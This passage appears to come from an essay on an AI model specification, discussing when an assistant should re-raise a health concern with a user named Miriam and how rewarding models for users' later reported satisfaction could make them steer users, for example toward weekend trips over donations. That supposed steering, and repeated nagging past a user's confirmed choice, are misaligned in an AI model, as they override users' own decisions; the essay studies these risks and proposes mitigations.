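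This works well for cake, but the campaign is a harder case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that nearly every consideration supports, so they offer little guidance in difficult cases. If Miriam confirms her choice in October and then misses three more appointments, it isn't clear how often the assistant should ask again. Asking every week would be nagging, but never asking again would ignore her worsening condition. A good human assistant would probably speak up again when something important changed, such as a new test result or a sharp fall in the campaign's chances, and that seems a reasonable standard for an AI too.

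Training could also bring the sorting back unintentionally. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever users report greater satisfaction with their lives six months later. If people who spend $300 on a weekend away report a larger improvement than people who give it to an eye clinic, the model may come to recommend weekends away over donations. Developers can reduce this risk by using well-being surveys to look for harm to users, and by separately rewarding the model for doing what users ask within the limits that protect other people. Miriam would then get the same help with her gift whether or not it increased the satisfaction she reported.
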